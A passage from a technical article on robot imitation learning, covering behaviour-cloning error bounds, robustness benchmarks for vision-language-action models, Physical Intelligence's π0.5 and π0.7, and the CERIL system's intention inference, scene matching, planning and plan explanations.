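Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the older analysis often overestimates behavioural cloning's error on long tasks. Their argument is simplest when the expert always does the same thing in the same state. If a candidate rule would depart from the expert somewhere in one run out of ten, each demonstration has a one-in-ten chance of exposing it, whether the run lasts 100 steps or 1,000. The chance that 50 demonstrations all fail to expose it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent. Until a learner first departs from the expert, it visits exactly the states the expert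 would have visited.

This reasoning is based on the number of faulty runs instead of faulty steps. It applies to cloning with the standard logarithmic loss when the policy uses the same rule at every step. If the total reward for a run has a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the length of the task. If each step can earn a separate reward, doubling the length doubles the number needed; under the older analysis, it would quadruple. Foster and colleagues tested the fixed-range prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the gap between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the run.

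The brake-light policy looks much worse by this standard. It is right on 996 of 1,000 frames, but it makes at least one mistake in every drive that involves braking. Even if it gives a probability of 0.996 to repeating the last action and 0.004 to changing it, it scores about −26 on the made-up drive, while the driver's true rule would score zero. Enough training should therefore favour the true rule, if the network can represent it and the training procedure finds it. This agrees with Spencer and colleagues' view of the benchmarks.

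The result's application to real robots is limited because the candidate policies must include the expert's own, and because quadratic growth can return when the expert acts partly at random, as a human teacher might. The theorem also compares learner and expert only on the demonstrated task, with starting scenes drawn from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee for a dock with a different slot lit.

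### Policies in altered scenes

Most large robot policies in 2025 and 2026 are vision-language-action models. These are networks that first learn from images and text on the web, then train on demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, where the best models succeed in more than 95 percent of attempts. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), scores above 90 percent largely reflect memorised mappings from the training set rather than an understanding of the instructions. Its benchmark changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the test procedure as 200 episodes for each type of change in each of four groups of tasks.

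*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) keeps LIBERO's tasks but varies the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout of the objects. Rewording preserves the instruction's meaning, for example by replacing "pick up" with "grasp" (*Libra-VLA*, 2026). In the official procedure, a model trains only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations before being tested on the altered versions (*StarVLA-α*, 2026). LIBERO-Plus therefore measures how well a policy handles new situations within the same tasks, and gives no evidence about new tasks.

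*LIBERO-Plus* reported that OpenVLA, an open-source model, succeeded in 15.6 percent of the altered scenes, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved fine-tuning, in 69.6 percent. Later models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested ABot-M0 on 10,030 variants without extra training, and its success rate fell from 96.75 percent on ordinary LIBERO to 80.03 percent. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own model, trained on the official demonstrations, succeeded in 87.8 percent of the altered scenes, compared with 98.2 percent of the original ones.

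| Model | All altered scenes | Moved camera | Changed starting pose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 15.6% | 0.8% | 3.5% | *LIBERO-Plus* |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | *LIBERO-Plus* |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% | *RoboSeed* |
| ΔWAM | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% | *ΔWAM* |

The averages hide large differences between types of change. ABot-M0 succeeds in about 95 percent of scenes with changed lighting but only 61 percent with a changed starting pose. An unfamiliar pose resembles the aftermath of a mistake, since the arm is somewhere the demonstrations may never have put it. ΔWAM seems to have largely solved that problem, but it still fails in about 40 percent of scenes with a moved camera. The model from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds in only 9.8 percent of such scenes. It handles reworded instructions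 well because a separate planner interprets them, but it has trouble adapting its movements to unfamiliar object positions.

The conclusion in *LIBERO-PRO* is too harsh for the newer models, at least where the task stays the same, because simple memorisation of scenes and movements cannot easily explain success rates above 80 percent. But a person who had learned to put a bowl on a plate would hardly notice a change in camera position.

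### Broad data and unfamiliar homes

More varied demonstrations can help a robot distinguish the right rule from a wrong one that fits the original demonstrations equally well. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has tried this on a large scale. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that controls a two-armed robot on wheels. Its training data include about 400 hours of such robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. But in the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, such as other robots, laboratory tasks and captioned web images.

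The company tested the robot in three real homes that were not in the training data, with instructions such as "place the dishes in the sink". Many of the tasks took two to five minutes and involved several objects, and the researchers report that the robot succeeded consistently. In mock homes, they varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while holding the amount of data constant, and performance generally improved with more locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. Models trained only on the household robots' data did much worse, even when the data came from the test homes.

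That is strong evidence that directly trained policies can handle new situations, but the robot still struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes repeatedly opened and closed a drawer while putting things away.

π0.5 does not work entirely without something like an intention. It first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then chooses movements to carry it out. People had labelled the training data with these subtasks. The label looks like one of CERIL's intentions, but the network predicts it from the images and the instruction instead of inferring it as the cause of a teacher's actions. When the researchers kept the labels in training but skipped the written subtask at run time, the model still came second among the versions they compared, ahead of one in which an expert human chose the subtasks. Removing the labels from training as well made performance significantly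 worse. So the robot gained from learning about subtasks, and much of that gain remained when it did not state them explicitly.

### Tasks without demonstrations

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with results relevant to new tasks as well as new situations. Physical Intelligence trained this successor on failed and clumsy attempts along with good ones, and labelled each attempt with its speed, quality and mistakes. At run time, the prompt specifies high quality and no mistakes. Another network can supply pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

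One test used instructions that contradicted the training data, in which robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. A policy can predict those actions perfectly without using the instruction, much as the driving policy ignored the road. When the researchers asked for the reverse, earlier models struggled, but π0.7 could do it. It could also take food from a microwave back to a fridge, another reversal of its training data, though it needed the generated pictures for that task.

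The model also folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. It succeeded in 80 percent of attempts, compared with 80.6 percent for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. On the smaller robots in the training data, operators often tilted the gripper to grasp the cloth. π0.7 grasped it vertically, which suited the larger arms better. Katz claimed that CERIL could reach a demonstrated goal using different movements from the demonstrator's, and π0.7 did this without a hand-written planner.

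π0.7 needed only an instruction to do some short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, including scooping rice into a cooker, wiping a pair of headphones and pressing the plunger of a French press. The variety of the training data seems to explain this. Removing the most diverse fifth of the robot data reduced performance on such tasks substantially, while removing a random fifth reduced it much less.

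Longer tasks needed more help. According to Ai and colleagues, simply asking the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, so a person had to talk it through steps such as picking up the potato and opening the fryer. The researchers then trained another policy on those spoken steps, and the robot could do the task alone about as well as with live coaching. The model supplied the skills without a demonstration of the movements for this task, but a person had to demonstrate the plan by giving the steps in order. CERIL leaves that ordering to its planner and stored recipes.

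Ai and colleagues put success rates at often above 90 percent on tasks in the training data, and at 60 to 80 percent on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. They add that the data is so large and varied that it is hard to tell which tasks are really new. The company's own robots had never used an air fryer in this way, but similar appliances appeared in its videos of people and in datasets from other laboratories.

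## CERIL: from one demonstration to a new plan

π0.7 depended on a very large collection of robot data, whereas CERIL learns a task from one recording. It can manage with so little because programmers wrote down beforehand which objects, actions and intentions it might encounter. Katz developed the system with Di-Wei Huang, Theresa Hauge, Rodolphe Gentili and James Reggia, and the group published it in a series of papers from 2016 to 2018.

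The teacher records a task in SMILE, and abduction turns the recorded events into intentions. A matching procedure then connects the objects in the recording to those in front of the robot, and finally an HTN planner generates the robot's own actions. The robot is a Baxter, a humanoid upper body with two seven-jointed arms and a depth camera on its head. It works on a mock dock with 3D-printed drives and real lights and switches.

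### A recording without a camera

SMILE stands for Simulator for Maryland Imitation Learning Environment. The teacher presses a button to choose the left or right hand before moving an object, and can undo mistakes with another button. SMILE saves a video and a text file that lists the events in order, and CERIL uses the text file. Each entry gives the type of event, the hand and usually the object. Entries for movements also give the destination and the object's exact position relative to it.

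The file contains no joint angles, body movements or statement of what the teacher was trying to do. The University of Maryland's 2020 project page, *Imitation Learning by Cognitive Robots*, describes the demonstrator as "effectively invisible" to the robot. CERIL therefore avoids hard problems such as finding a person's hands in a video, converting the teacher's viewpoint into the robot's, and allowing for arms of different lengths.

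CERIL's inference assumes that the record of events is complete and correct. Katz considers this realistic for a virtual environment, and it is realistic for SMILE. But a technician could teach CERIL by servicing a real dock in front of it only if another program first turned the camera footage into the same kind of event list. CERIL uses Baxter's camera only after the demonstration, to view the scene in which the robot has to act.

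A single click in SMILE also leaves out much of what a robot has to do. To grasp a drive, Baxter needs a position for its gripper relative to the drive and a series of joint angles that brings the gripper there without hitting anything. The robot's plan therefore always contains more levels of detail than the recording.

### From ten events to four intentions

To explain the ten events in which the teacher discards the faulty drive, CERIL follows its stored causal relations backwards. In three of the events, the left hand grasps drive one, moves it to the discard bin and lets go. The relations in Katz's appendix lead from there to the explanation in four steps:

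1. "Put down the held object in the bin" can cause the move and the release.
2. "Move the drive to the bin, with the grippers free" can cause the grasp followed by the putting down.
3. "Move the drive to the bin" can cause that in turn. It also has versions in which the robot must first empty one or both grippers.
4. "Discard the drive" can cause the move to the bin, and so can "move the drive to a free spot".

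The intention to move the drive to the bin specifies an object and a destination, but not which hand to use. Similarly, the intention "set switch one to off" explains the recorded event "press switch one to off with the left hand" without specifying a hand.

CERIL ends up with two explanations, after a preference for explanations with the fewest intentions has removed longer ones:

| Recorded events | One explanation | The other explanation |
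|---|---|---|
| Right hand grasps the drawer, moves it, lets go | Open the drawer | Open the drawer |
| Left hand presses switch one | Set switch one to off | Set switch one to off |
| Left hand grasps drive one, moves it to the bin, lets go | Discard drive one | Move drive one to a free spot, in the bin |
| Right hand grasps the drawer, moves it back, lets go | Close the drawer | Close the drawer |

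The two explanations differ only because of how a programmer defined the intentions. "Discard" always ends at the bin, while "move to a free spot" can also end on the table or on top of the dock. CERIL can try the explanations in any order, and if the planner fails with one, it tries the other.

CERIL looks for the highest-level intentions its knowledge base allows because these leave the planner the most freedom. If the inference had stopped at "press with the left hand", the robot would have to use its left arm even where that arm couldn't reach.

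CERIL relies on a lot of stored knowledge, but Katz argues that it still has to infer, because no stored intention explains a whole demonstration. The programmers supplied "open the drawer" and "discard the drive", but not the four-part sequence. He compares the inference to parsing a new sentence with a known grammar. The comparison fits because CERIL can interpret demonstrations that its programmers never anticipated, as long as the teacher uses familiar pieces. If no stored intention explains an event, the event stays in the explanation unchanged, so the robot would copy that step instead of leaving it out.

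CERIL can also add a learned skill to its knowledge base. In one example, the teacher pressed switch three, grasped drive three, moved it to the bin and released it. CERIL explained these four events with two intentions, and the pair was saved as "discard bad drive". In a new demonstration of 14 events, the teacher opened the drawer, got rid of drives two and one in the same way, and closed the drawer. CERIL explained these events as opening the drawer, discarding bad drive two, discarding bad drive one, and closing the drawer.

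Skills learned from short demonstrations can therefore help CERIL interpret longer ones. This is a small step towards new tasks, because the teacher still had to demonstrate the longer task. The new entry is also only a name for two intentions CERIL already had. Neither includes a red light, so the word "bad" in the user's label has no effect on what the robot does.

### Matching the old scene to the new one

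Before it can plan, CERIL has to find the objects in the real dock that correspond to drive one and switch one.

CERIL represents each scene as a tree of parts. The dock is the root, and below it are the drawer, the case and a module for each slot. Each module contains a slot, a light and a switch. While a drive is inserted, it sits below its slot in the tree. CERIL compares the two trees recursively, so to compare two docks it first compares their modules, and to compare two modules it first compares their parts.

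At the bottom of the tree, CERIL scores two parts by how similar their colours and shapes are. Further up, it uses weighted bipartite matching, which pairs the members of two groups so that the total score is as high as possible. For two assemblies $a$ and $b$, the procedure amounts to

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \max_{M} \sum_{(c,d) \in M} \text{sim}(c,d)$$

where $M$ is a way of pairing the parts of $a$ with the parts of $b$, using each part at most once. Parts have to be of the same type, so a light can't match a switch.

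This example uses a dock with three slots and simpler scores than CERIL's. Two modules get one point if their lights are the same colour and another if their slots are both full or both empty. In the recording, slot one holds a drive and has a red light, while the other two slots are empty and their lights are off. In the new dock, slot one is empty, slot two holds a drive and has a green light, and slot three holds a drive and has a red light.

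| | New slot one (empty, off) | New slot two (drive, green) | New slot three (drive, red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded slot one (drive, red) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Recorded slot two (empty, off) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded slot three (empty, off) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pairing each slot with the one in the same position gives a total of 0. Pairing recorded slot one with new slot two gives at most 3, and pairing it with new slot three gives 4. CERIL therefore replaces "drive one" with the drive in slot three, and "switch one" with switch three. The other two recorded slots can be paired either way for the same total, and the choice doesn't matter because the teacher never touched them.

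The red light outweighs the slot's position because position isn't part of the score. The tree does store each part's position, since the robot needs it to reach the part.

Katz's fixed matching rule picks the best available match, and he does not describe a minimum score. If none of the lights were red, the rule could still pair the recorded slot with one that holds a healthy drive, and the robot would discard that drive. If two lights were red, the robot would discard only one drive, because the explanation contains only one discard. A person who understood the teacher's purpose would probably do nothing in the first case and discard both drives in the second.

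The comparison also uses only the initial state of each scene. Katz suggests that a later version could consider the whole demonstration. The physical robot cannot see the slots until the drawer is open. According to the University of Maryland's supplement, the robot then inspects the slots and lights and updates the matching, so part of the process happens after the arm has begun to move.

### Swapping two drives

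The most complicated skill CERIL learned was swapping a drive beside a red light with one beside a green light. In SMILE, the teacher took out one drive with each hand, then put each drive into the other's slot, again using one hand for each.

Baxter can't do it this way, because its left arm has difficulty reaching the slots. When the HTN planner tries a recipe that uses the left arm there, the motion planner finds no suitable movement and reports a failure. The HTN planner then backtracks and tries other recipes until it finds a plan that works:

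1. The right gripper takes the first drive out of its slot and hands it to the left gripper.
2. The left gripper puts the drive down on top of the dock.
3. The right gripper moves the second drive into the slot that the first one came from.
4. The left gripper passes the first drive back to the right gripper.
5. The right gripper inserts the first drive into the slot that the second one came from.

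The teacher never passed a drive from one hand to the other or put one on top of the dock. The final arrangement is the same as in the demonstration, but a robot that copied the teacher's choice of hands would have got stuck at the slots.

Baxter needs three exchanges to pass a drive from one gripper to the other, because its arms are too thick for both grippers to be near the drive's handle at once. The drive goes to the second gripper, back to the first, and then to the second again, and the grippers hold it by its side during these exchanges.

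A programmer had stored the three exchanges in this manoeuvre as a recipe, along with two simpler kinds of hand-off for other objects. The knowledge base also contains seven recipes for moving an object when the grippers are free, one for every combination of grasping, handing off and putting down. The planner worked out which of these recipes the swap required, given Baxter's reach and the order of the steps. This is still generalisation to a new situation, because neither the teacher nor the programmer had specified this plan for a swap.

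### What people have to supply

Before CERIL can learn anything, a person Katz calls the domain author has to describe the domain to it in code. The job has three parts.

**Objects.** The author specifies the shape of each object and the positions from which a gripper can grasp it, such as the point three inches above a drive where the gripper should pause before closing in. The author also lists the possible relations between objects (a drive can be in a slot, on a table or in the bin) and designs the tree that represents the whole scene. Each link in the tree stores a part's position relative to the object it belongs to, so CERIL can update the expected position of every drive in the drawer when the robot opens it.

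**Actions.** The author writes each primitive operator as a small program. The grasping program fails if the gripper is already holding something, and otherwise records that the gripper now holds the object. The program for changing an arm's joint angles also has to move any object in that arm's gripper.

**Intentions.** The author also writes the planner's recipes as programs, which can return different steps depending on the scene. The recipe for "set the switch" chooses the gripper that can reach the switch more easily. If that gripper has to put an object down first, the recipe has it pick the object up again afterwards.

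The causal relations between intentions and their steps have to be written twice. Katz wrote them in the programming language Matlab for the planner, which works from an intention to the steps that carry it out, and in Python for abduction, which works from steps back to the intentions that could have caused them.

The Python version takes a sequence of steps and returns every intention that could have directly caused it. Suppose the left arm moves to the dock's case and the gripper lets go of drive one. The teacher may have wanted to put the drive on the case, or may only have wanted a free hand to press a switch, so the program returns both intentions. It also has to use the state of the scene, because the event "release with the left gripper" doesn't specify what the gripper was holding.

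Katz's appendix lists 30 core relations for the dock, but the list leaves out much of the work, including the geometry of each grasp and the checks for collisions. The relations are also tailored to Baxter. In 2020, the University of Maryland group was adapting CERIL to a very different robot from the University of Virginia. The group described the work as quite challenging, in part because that robot's touch and force sensors raised new questions about learning and control.

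### Why the knowledge is code

Planning researchers often describe an action by listing the facts that must hold before it and the facts it changes. A computer can reason about such lists in either direction, so if CERIL used them, it might be able to derive the relations from effects to causes automatically. Katz chose ordinary programs instead because robots need calculations that are hard to express as lists of facts.

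To put down a held object, for example, the robot must find a place where the object won't touch anything else, which is a difficult geometric problem. CERIL solves it by generating many candidate places and testing them for collisions. Even pressing a switch requires the program to use the switch's current position to calculate where the gripper should go.

The most obvious drawback is the duplicated work, since no general method can run an arbitrary program backwards to find its possible inputs. The two versions can also disagree. Katz's proof that CERIL's inference exactly reverses its planning assumes that the author's Python program correctly reverses the planning recipes. If the author added a new kind of hand-off to the recipes and forgot to add it to the Python program, the robot could perform that hand-off but would not recognise it in a demonstration.

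CERIL's planner also can't inspect the programs. It can run a recipe and detect whether it fails, but it has no list of conditions and effects from which to work out an alternative. A classical planner, which builds plans from such lists instead of recipes, might find a plan when the recipe's author has forgotten a case. Katz proposes moving to goal-task networks, a newer kind of planning that can combine recipes with explicit goals, but he did not implement this.

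CERIL still needs an expert to do all this work, but only once per domain. Afterwards, a teacher can demonstrate any number of tasks without programming. A technician could teach a robot a new way to service the dock, for example, but not how to service a machine that no programmer had described.

### Explaining the plan to a user

The same stored knowledge lets CERIL answer questions about its own plans. For example, after watching a teacher replace a faulty drive with a spare, the robot plans to remove drive two and insert drive five. A user asks why it picked up drive two with its right hand.

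CERIL finds the answer in a causal plan graph, a record of the whole plan that contains two kinds of nodes. Aims are the intentions and actions at every level of the plan. Predicates are facts about the scene at each moment, such as "slot two is empty". Four types of link connect them:

| Link | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | An aim | One of its smaller aims | Moving drive five → grasping drive five |
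| Precondition | An aim | A fact it requires | Inserting drive five → slot two is empty |
| Postcondition | A fact | An aim that makes it true | Slot two is empty → picking up drive two |
| Persistence | A fact | The same fact one step earlier | Slot two is empty → slot two was already empty |

CERIL uses only aim links when it interprets a demonstration, and Katz added the other three for explanations. The graph represents causes among intentions, so postcondition links run from the intended result to the action. For example, wanting an empty slot is a reason for picking up the drive, even though picking up the drive empties the slot. In this sense, a goal at the end of the plan can cause an action near the beginning.

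The planner doesn't have to produce postcondition and persistence links itself. If $P^{(T)}$ is the set of facts that hold at step $T$, the facts in $P^{(T+1)}$ but not in $P^{(T)}$ are the ones the latest action made true, and the facts in both sets persisted.

To answer a question, CERIL looks for the shortest causal chain from a fact in the final state to the action the user asked about. Most links have length 1. Persistence links have length 0, since repeating a fact adds nothing to an answer. A precondition link has length $1 - (1/2)^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels between its aim and the top of the plan, so chains through high-level aims are shorter.

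In the example, a postcondition link connects the final fact, that light two is green, to putting drive five in slot two. A precondition link connects that action to the slot being empty, and another postcondition link connects the empty slot to picking up drive two. The chain means that the robot picked up drive two to make room for drive five, which would turn the light green. If putting drive five in the slot is a top-level aim, then $d = 0$ and the chain totals $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$. A similar chain through a detailed aim two levels down would total $1 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.75$, so CERIL would prefer the simpler version.

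On screen, the user can step through the plan and see the scene before and after each action, then choose an end goal from a menu. CERIL leaves out arm movements that don't change any of the stored facts. It also avoids redundant phrases such as "put drive one in slot one so that drive one is in slot one". The author has to write one function that detects such repetitions and another that turns each node into readable text.

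These answers don't always describe how the planner reached its decision. The graph treats every fact in the final state as something the robot wanted, including side effects. Putting drive one in slot one also leaves the right gripper empty, so if the gripper stays empty, the menu can offer "right gripper is empty" as the reason for inserting the drive. The HTN planner also follows recipes rather than searching for actions that would make a fact true, and CERIL works out the postconditions afterwards. The answer gives a valid reason why the action was useful, but whoever wrote the recipe may have included that step for a different reason.

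Katz tested the method on the graphs from 32 trials with the dock. Even after he removed the arm movements, each graph contained between 16 and 50 aims, too many to show a user all at once. He counted the chains in two of the graphs, one of the smallest and one of the largest. In the worst cases, more than 1,000 chains connected an action to an end goal, but no such pair had more than three shortest chains.

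The method reliably reduces the number of answers, at least in those two graphs, but the counts don't measure whether the answers help anyone. Katz found the answers reasonably convincing when he inspected them, but left testing them with users to future work. The interface already has buttons for voting an answer up or down, and he suggested the votes could later help CERIL choose between chains of equal length.

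## The EXPLAIN algorithm and the choice between explanations

CERIL infers intentions with an algorithm called EXPLAIN. Given a recorded list of events, EXPLAIN returns every sequence of high-level intentions that could have produced them. A long demonstration can have thousands of such sequences, so CERIL also needs a rule for choosing among them. The algorithm and several such rules grew out of 1980s research on medical diagnosis by James Reggia, Katz's supervisor.

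### Covering a set of symptoms

A patient can have several disorders at once, and each may account for only some of the symptoms. Reggia, Nau and Wang (1983), in *Diagnostic expert systems based on a set covering model*, treated diagnosis as a set covering problem, an approach that became known as parsimonious covering theory. The knowledge base lists disorders, manifestations (whatever a doctor can observe), and which disorders can cause which manifestations. A cover is a set of disorders that contains at least one possible cause of each manifestation the patient has.

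Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough and a sore throat, and the knowledge base contains three disorders. Influenza can cause all three symptoms, tonsillitis can cause the fever and the sore throat, and bronchitis can cause the cough. There are five covers: influenza alone, influenza with either or both of the others, and tonsillitis with bronchitis.

The theory then discards covers that fail a parsimony criterion. Minimum cardinality keeps the covers with the fewest members, which here leaves only influenza. Irredundancy rejects any cover that would still explain everything without one of its members. That rules out influenza with bronchitis but keeps both influenza alone and tonsillitis with bronchitis.

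In *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Peng and Reggia (1986) asked when such criteria are guaranteed to keep the most probable diagnosis. If each disorder affects one person in 100, independently of the others, tonsillitis and bronchitis occur together in one person in 10,000. Influenza is then about a hundred times likelier than the pair, assuming that each disorder reliably causes its symptoms. But if influenza affected only one person in 100,000, the pair would be about ten times likelier, and minimum cardinality would discard the more probable diagnosis. According to Katz's summary of later work on the theory, the smallest covers tend to include the most likely one when all the possible causes are rare, about equally common, and likely to produce their effects.

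### Ordered effects and chains of causes

The basic theory ignores the order of symptoms and has only two layers, disorders and manifestations. Explaining a demonstration requires more structure, because grasping and then releasing an object differs from doing the reverse, and because intentions cause smaller intentions before they cause any action. Researchers had already added order and causal chains separately, but Katz believes CERIL's version was the first to combine them.

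Let $V$ be the set of everything that can be a cause or an effect. In CERIL, each member of $V$ has a label such as "grasp", the state of the scene just before it, and a list of parameters such as the drive and the hand. With $V^*$ for the set of all finite sequences of members of $V$, the causal knowledge is a relation

$$C \subseteq V \times V^*$$

in which a pair $(u, \langle v_1, \dots, v_m \rangle)$ means that $u$ can cause $v_1$ to $v_m$ in that order. Parameters can include exact positions, so $C$ may be infinite and a programmer can't write it out as a list. EXPLAIN consults it through the hand-written Python program, which computes

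$$\text{causes}(\langle v \rangle) = \{u \in V : (u, \langle v \rangle) \in C\}$$

These pairs combine into covering trees, in which every parent and its ordered children form a pair in $C$ and the root accounts for all the leaves. A cover of a demonstration is a sequence of roots whose trees, placed side by side, have exactly the observed events as their leaves. The observed events therefore cover themselves, since each one can be a single-node tree.

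A cover is top-level if no consecutive part of it can be the effect of something higher. EXPLAIN returns only top-level covers, which can still contain recorded events that no stored intention explains.

### Filling the table

A simplified example with four events shows how EXPLAIN finds these covers. The teacher presses a switch, grasps a drive, moves it to the discard bin and releases it. The knowledge base has five rules:

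- Set-switch can cause press.
- Put-down can cause move, release.
- Move-object can cause grasp, put-down.
- Discard can cause move-object.
- Move-to-free-spot can cause move-object.

EXPLAIN begins by building a table with an entry for every stretch of consecutive events. Each entry lists any single intention or action that could account for the whole stretch. At the start, each event accounts for itself. In every later round, EXPLAIN joins neighbouring entries into sequences and uses the causes program to check whether anything could have caused each sequence.

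| Events | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | press | set-switch | | |
| 2 | grasp | | | |
| 3 | move | | | |
| 4 | release | | | |
| 3–4 | | put-down | | |
| 2–4 | | | move-object | discard, move-to-free-spot |

Move-object can't appear until round 2 because one of its effects, put-down, enters the table only in round 1. Likewise, discard can't appear until move-object is in the table. A fourth round adds nothing new, so EXPLAIN stops filling the table. While filling it, EXPLAIN keeps the older entries and records the children of each new one so that it can assemble complete explanations.

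### Assembling the covers

EXPLAIN now builds complete explanations from left to right. Whenever it adds an entry, it checks whether something in the table could have caused that entry, or that entry together with those just before it. If so, the explanation is not top-level, and EXPLAIN abandons it.

1. For event 1, EXPLAIN tries press and rejects it because set-switch can cause it. It keeps set-switch.
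2. For event 2, it tries grasp, which has no cause of its own in these rules. It could continue with move and release, but put-down can cause those two. It could continue with put-down, but move-object can cause grasp followed by put-down. Both continuations fail.
3. For events 2 to 4 together, it tries move-object and rejects it because discard can cause it.
4. For the same three events, it tries discard and then move-to-free-spot. Nothing higher can cause either, and both reach the end of the recording.

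The four events have ten covers, since there are two ways to account for the press and five ways to account for the rest. The check removes eight, leaving two top-level covers, "set-switch, discard" and "set-switch, move-to-free-spot".

Minimum cardinality can't choose between the remaining two because each contains two intentions. Katz proposed a new criterion, minimum parameters, which counts the distinct parameter values in an explanation. Written with their parameters, the two covers are:

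| Explanation | Distinct values |
|---|---|
| set-switch(switch one, off), discard(drive one) | 3 |
| set-switch(switch one, off), move-to-free-spot(drive one, bin) | 4 |

Discard doesn't have to name the bin, so the explanation that contains it wins.

### What the proofs cover

Katz proved that EXPLAIN is sound and complete, meaning that it returns all the top-level covers and nothing else. The proof for the table is by induction on the height of the covering trees. For example, if an intention's tree has height three, its children's trees have height at most two, so they are already in the table when EXPLAIN tries every way of joining neighbouring entries in round 3. During assembly, EXPLAIN tries every entry at every dividing point, and rejects an explanation only when it finds a higher cause for part of it.

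Both guarantees are relative to $C$. EXPLAIN finds every explanation the stored knowledge allows, but these may not include what the teacher had in mind.

They also apply only to explanations in which each intention accounts for consecutive events. The plan recogniser in *SLIM* (Mirsky and Gal, 2017) uses a more permissive definition, in which an agent can switch back and forth between plans. If the teacher at the dock grasped the drive with one hand, pressed the switch with the other, and then moved and released the drive, the five rules above would give "grasp, set-switch, put-down" and miss discard. CERIL's full rules handle this case, but only because a programmer wrote a rule that allows moving an object to cause a put-down alone when the object is already in a gripper.

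Mirsky and Gal designed their program to follow actions as they happen. When a cook has only poured flour and sugar, many cakes are still possible, and the program has to avoid storing a full plan for each. EXPLAIN can run after the recording ends, so it doesn't need to predict future steps, but it still has to handle many explanations for the recorded ones.

### How long it takes

Four quantities besides the demonstration's length $N$ determine the worst-case time for filling the table. $M$ is the length of the longest sequence that one intention can directly cause. $U$ is the largest number of single intentions that can cover the same sequence, $L$ is the length of the longest causal chain, and $X$ is the time taken by one call to the causes program. Katz derives the bound

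$$O\big(L\,(M U^{M+1} N^{M+3} + M^{M+1} U^{M^2+M} N^{M^2+1}(U+X))\big)$$

When the other quantities are fixed, this bound is a polynomial in $N$ whose highest power is $N^{M^2+1}$. In the example above, $M$ is 2, so the highest power is $N^5$, and a demonstration twice as long could take 32 times as long to process. In CERIL's robot domain, however, $M$ is as high as 6, which makes the highest power $N^{37}$. Doubling the length would multiply the bound by about 137 billion.

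Katz calls the algorithms "essentially fixed-parameter tractable", with caveats. In complexity theory, that term normally requires the exponent of $N$ to stay fixed as the parameter grows, but in this bound the exponent grows too. The bound is also very loose, because it counts every possible pairing of a cause with a sequence of effects, including the great majority that no rule allows, and most sequences in CERIL's knowledge base have only two or three members.

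Assembling the covers takes time polynomial in $N$ and in $T$, the number of top-level covers. But $T$ can grow exponentially with $N$, and no algorithm that lists every explanation can avoid this. EXPLAIN produces the covers one at a time, so a program that uses it can stop early.

### Eleven robot demonstrations

Katz ran EXPLAIN on eight demonstrations with the hard-drive dock and three in which the teacher stacked toy blocks into pairs of letters. Each demonstration contained between 7 and 39 events, and EXPLAIN took less than a second on each.

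| Demonstration | Events | Seconds | Top-level covers | After minimum cardinality | After minimum parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a faulty drive | 10 | 0.01 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Replace it with a spare | 14 | 0.03 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap two drives | 16 | 0.03 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stack "IL" | 24 | 0.12 | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| Stack "AI" | 30 | 0.28 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| Stack "UM" | 39 | 0.97 | 8,192 | 1 | 1 |

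The large numbers for the blocks come from a harmless ambiguity in the knowledge base. A gripper counts as a possible destination, so the teacher may have intended to move a block directly to its place, or to move it to the gripper and then to its place. Each move takes three events and doubles the number of explanations, so the 39 events for "UM" make 13 moves and $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ explanations. Minimum cardinality removes the ambiguity because the detour through the gripper always adds an intention.

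Irredundancy removes none of the 8,192 explanations. A sequence with the detour is longer than necessary, but deleting either half of the detour would leave some events unexplained.

### Emergency plans in Monroe County

Eleven demonstrations are too few to test an algorithm, and the group that built CERIL also wrote the knowledge base for them. Katz therefore also used the Monroe Plan Corpus, a standard test set for plan recognition that Blaylock and Allen published in 2005. It contains 5,000 plans for emergency crews in Monroe County, New York. An HTN planner generated each plan from one randomly chosen goal, such as clearing a wrecked car or repairing a power line.

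The University of Maryland's supplement gives an example in which the goal is to provide medical attention to a person. A driver takes a truck to the Strong hospital, the person climbs in, the driver continues to Park Ridge hospital, the person climbs out, and the staff there treat the person. EXPLAIN receives these five actions and must infer the goal, including which person it concerned.

Katz wrote a new causes program for this domain. It contains the same relations as the planner's recipes, but they run from effects to causes. The corpus was difficult to work with because it doesn't record the state of the county at each step. For example, cleaning up a hazard on a road can cause a single action, a call to the US emergency agency FEMA, which doesn't specify the road. If there were 20 locations, the call could refer to any of 380 ordered pairs of start and end points. Two such calls in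 one plan would allow more than 144,000 combinations.

To narrow these down, Katz used a program that reconstructs part of each state from the facts that each task and action in the stored plan requires or changes. This probably makes the test somewhat easier than real plan recognition, because the stored plan includes the goal EXPLAIN has to find, and the reconstruction adds only facts connected with that plan. A real county could have three hazardous roads on the same day, but the reconstructed state would include only the one the crew dealt with.

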